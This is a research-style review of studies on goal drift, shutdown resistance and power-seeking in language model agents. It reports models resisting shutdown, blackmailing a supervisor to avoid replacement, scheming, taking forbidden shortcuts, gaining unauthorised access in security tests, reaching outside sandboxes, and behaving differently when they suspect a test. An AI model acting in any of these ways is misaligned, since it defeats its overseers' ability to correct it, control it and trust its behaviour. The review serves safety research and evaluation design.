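*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists three causes of inconsistent errors, some of which are easier to remove than others. A model may lose track of information it saw earlier, never look for information it needs, or understand the situation and make the wrong choice anyway. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision, then offering the model a tool for finding out more. Errors that survived both changes would probably come from the model's values.

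The author expects lost information to explain most of the errors but has not tested this. If the author is right, better memory would remove much of the incoherence without changing the models' goals. A model that gathers too little information resembles the models that measured each block once. The lost information can also include the goal itself.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as a task goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 rounds, the model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other aim but contained no instruction to change its goal.

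The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that goes to suitable stocks. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models whose goal was to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those whose goal was to minimise emissions. All the models drifted much less when the instructions called the goal their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other. In the hardest test, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

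Money is a standard example of a convergent means, yet the models gave up the goal of making profit more readily than the goal of reducing emissions. This is possibly because their training already favoured protecting the environment, so pressure to drop the profit goal pushed them towards their default behaviour. The messages used to apply pressure may also have differed in strength between the two cases.

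In another version of the experiment, making money was an instrumental goal. The model had to grow the fund to a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. It was told that profit was only a temporary step and that it should sell the polluting stocks afterwards. All four models drifted more after a longer period of making money, though some drifted far more than others. They sometimes kept buying the wrong stocks and sometimes failed to sell the ones they had.

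Arike and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the danger that a system adopts a means, such as money or power, as a lasting goal. Their further experiments suggest a different process, in which models increasingly continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grows, and this is closer to habit than to a new desire. A system that drifted in this way might keep gathering resources after they had stopped serving its goal, but it would have no particular reason to find another way to get them if someone blocked the usual one.

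### Newer models and longer tasks

Later models resist this kind of pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the fund experiment, reports that most leading models of early 2026 kept to their goal when emails and articles pushed them away from it. But when they took over a task whose record showed a weaker model drifting from the goal, they often continued in the same direction. How well a model generally obeyed its main instructions over conflicting ones was a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

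This matters when several agents share a long job. If a weak agent starts collecting permissions it does not need and then hands over to a stronger one, the stronger agent could imitate it and collect them more competently, even if it would not have started on its own. The experiment tested only investment decisions, so this is an extrapolation.

Resisting drift can make agents more dangerous as well as safer, because an agent that keeps to a good goal under pressure might keep to a bad one just as firmly. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to hold a goal for long currently limits the danger from deceptive agents.

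By late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of the studies described here measured those agents, and most tested models at least a year older. An agent that can finish such a task must avoid most serious lapses or recover from them, so incoherence no longer rules out long plans in general. The agent can still have high error-incoherence. If it completes nine such tasks in ten and fails at the tenth in a different way each time, nearly all its error is variance, but it still carries out most of its plans.

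A sufficiently able agent can succeed on long tasks without trying very hard, so success does not show that it uses its full ability. Researchers could test whether it does by applying the subtask method of Everitt and colleagues to day-long projects. They would measure skills such as searching, coding and checking separately, use the results to predict how often the agent would finish the whole project if it used those skills fully, and compare the prediction with how often it actually finishes.

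## Power-seeking and shutdown avoidance in language model agents

Language model agents sometimes resist shutdown or use access that nobody gave them. They rarely do this in tests that resemble ordinary office work, but do it much more often when their instructions stress a goal or the permitted way of reaching it doesn't work. It is less clear whether models that are more goal-directed in general also seek more power, because none of the studies described here measured both in the same models.

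### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

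Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of this. A prompt that tells a model both to solve the problems and to allow shutdown may leave unclear which matters more. When the team made the priority explicit and told three leading models how to comply, all three stopped resisting. They also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, the shutdown notice came only after a model had submitted its answers, and the models always complied.

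Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But he points out that they did so in a single task where resisting did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one model.

The DeepMind results are evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but they are consistent with instrumental convergence. A model that avoids shutdown only until it has finished its maths problems treats survival as a means to finishing them, like Omohundro's chess robot. A clear order to allow shutdown can outweigh this reason to survive without removing it, so the model might still resist in a situation its instructions don't cover.

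### Survival, the task or a story

A model might avoid shutdown because it values staying on, because it needs to stay on to finish its task, or because it is imitating what people and fictional AI characters do when threatened. Only the second reason is an example of instrumental convergence. The table lists changes to a test that could help tell these reasons apart.

| Change to the test | Values survival | Wants to finish the task | Imitates a story |
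|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Resists if the scene is still dramatic |
| A successor will finish the task equally well | Resists | Complies | May resist more |
| Same incentives, described in dull office terms | Resists | Resists | Mostly complies |
| Someone will shut down a different model | Has no reason to act | Acts only if the task needs that model | May protect it |

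The DeepMind team made the first change, and the models complied. Persistence does not help distinguish between the explanations, because a determined character in a story would also look for another way to reach a goal.

In an experiment by researchers at two University of California campuses, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down another model with which it had a friendly history (Fortune, 2026). Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing tasks or goals. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the team suggests that the models may be copying a human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers. The team also considers a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn such an aversion from human text, and neither involves reasoning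 that survival is useful for a task.

### Strengthening the goal in the instructions

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, placed models in fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

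Lynch and colleagues varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was about to replace the model. Either condition alone led some models to act harmfully, but models almost never did so when neither was present. A conflict over goals therefore made a difference, but the scenario also resembles a thriller plot, so the models may partly have been imitating fiction.

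*SchemeArena* (2026) tested an explicit long-term goal and outside pressure, separately and together. The goal had a larger effect than the pressure on scheming, which here means covertly pursuing an objective. Adding the goal raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four models: o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Qwen3.

Another Google DeepMind team found the same dependence on goals in a different setting. Fortune reports that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the team's prompts did not urge the model to pursue its goal. The team added that companies almost never include such urging in their own prompts.

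In these experiments, a model told that its goal matters above all else may break rules because it is pursuing the goal harder, or because it has concluded that the user wants it to break them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by stressing both the goal and the rules in the same prompt. If the model still broke the rules, it would be less likely that it had misunderstood what the user wanted.

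### Strengthening the goal in training

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as o1, with models trained on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, uses 76 tasks to test models for six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, copying themselves and pretending to share their developers' aims. The models trained directly by reinforcement learning showed the behaviour more often, as the researchers had expected. But the two groups also differed in ability and in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

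To avoid this problem, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) follows one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how often its responses to the same 76 tasks expressed the behaviour.

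| Stage of training | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of training | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the last two stages of training. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that solving a maths or coding problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards, and their result may not apply to training on long projects where extra access would help.

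The early peak is less certain than the later decline. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The decline could be partly an artefact of cutting off every response at 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason for longer, more of its later responses may have ended before they reached a plan. The benchmark also scores what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do.

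### Ordinary work with a tempting shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, such as dealing with a shortfall in a cloud budget or submitting an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

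The researchers ran each task under eight conditions, with 210 runs per condition. The table gives results for six of them.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
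| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models took an allowed shortcut far more often when it helped with the task. As in a devaluation test, this counts against a fixed habit. It is also the most direct evidence here that models take these shortcuts because they are useful.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and it also revealed some persistence in the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the records that the agent took the shortcut to complete the task in 83 runs, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. The default-policy formula predicts something similar for tasks where ordinary responses almost never succeed. Even so, the agent avoided the shortcut in over four in five runs with a blocked route. In one of them, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining budget shortfall and left the task unfinished.

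Calling the task critical made no difference. This may be because the models completed nearly 99% of tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut offered almost no advantage even when the stakes were higher. The same was true of planning in the original two-step game. The benchmark did not combine critical stakes with a blocked route, which would test this explanation.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) gave leading models the job of administering a computer system and found similarly low rates of power-seeking, estimated at 0 to about 5% depending on the model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected every case, so an insensitive test probably doesn't explain the low rates.

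Azarm and Wei found that exploiting flaws in the task and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems than power-seeking. But Omohundro and Bostrom both include protecting one's goals among the convergent means, so by their definition the power-seeking figures alone understate the pressure toward convergent means in these tests.

### Incidents and tests in late 2026

Some models have gone beyond their instructions in ways that affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)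 describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. The search targeted severe incidents, so it gives little evidence of how often models overstep in minor ways.

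In all these cases, the model's task was to get into a protected system, and it pursued access further than its testers intended. The incidents are therefore better evidence of excessive pursuit of a task than of a wish to survive. AISI describes one particularly persistent model. The testers' setup error had made its task impossible, and it kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

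Tests before release had given little warning about Mythos 5, and Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low".

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2.

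*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind, in which the model gets a routine task and something outside the sandbox would help to finish it. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures at deployment, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Clearer instructions also removed much of the behaviour in the shutdown experiments.

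The drop from 39% to 3.1% shows that newer models don't always seek more power than older ones. But Anthropic uses such tests before release to decide which behaviours to address, so the drop may reflect deliberate correction. We can't tell from it what effect greater goal-directedness would have had without that correction.

A 3.1% rate can still matter when an agent works for a long time. Over 50 independent opportunities, the agent would have a 79% chance of using outside credentials or files at least once. Real opportunities may be much less tempting than those in the test, which would lower that chance.

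### When a model suspects a test

Low rates are less reassuring if a model behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's own tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

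Suppose a model never seeks power when it suspects it is being tested, and seeks power half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, it will seek power in 2% of tests and 45% of real tasks.

Lynch and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of difference. In their experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it said it believed the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

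Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes its actions have no real effects may do things it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Models may be less suspicious during everyday tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of those 11. Their count includes only suspicion that a model expressed.

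### How to test the link directly

A direct test would measure goal-directedness and power-seeking in the same models, with ability held fixed. Researchers could train several versions of one model to pursue assigned goals more or less reliably, then keep only the versions that are equally good at the individual skills involved. Models from different companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison. Each version should also be able to carry out the power-gaining act when told to, so that a low rate of power-seeking can't be explained by inability.

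The subtask method of Everitt and colleagues could supply the goal-directedness score, using tasks in which power plays no part. Error-incoherence could not replace it, because it describes only a model's mistakes. The researchers would then give every version the same situations and calculate

effect of usefulness = rate when power helps − rate when power does not help

For the allowed shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, this difference is 8.1 − 0.5, or about 7.6 percentage points. The table uses invented figures to show three possible results. Each cell gives the rate of power-seeking when power helps, then the rate when it doesn't.

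| Result | Goal-directedness 0.4 | Goal-directedness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness matters more to goal-directed versions | 6%, 1% | 16%, 1% |
| Goal-directed versions take more of everything | 6%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Goal-directedness makes no difference | 6%, 1% | 6%, 1% |

Only the first result would support the view that partial goal-directedness weakens instrumental convergence. In the second, the more goal-directed version seeks power more often, but usefulness raises that rate by five points for both versions.

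The test would also have to vary the goals. Most experiments so far assign one goal per scenario, so they show that models will use a means that helps with the assigned goal, but not that models with very different goals converge on the same means. A better set would include goals that need money, goals that need information, and goals that the model's shutdown would help achieve. Blocking a model's first route to power would measure how persistently it seeks another.

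When rates are low, such a test needs many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% between two versions, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, requires about 435 independent runs of each. *Instrumental Choices* had 168 runs per model, spread over eight conditions.

The researchers would also need to score how well each version pursues its task separately from how well it respects limits. A version that follows all instructions more reliably might work harder at the task but also obey the rule against the shortcut more strictly. These effects could cancel out, and the test would find no link even if greater commitment to the task alone increases power-seeking.
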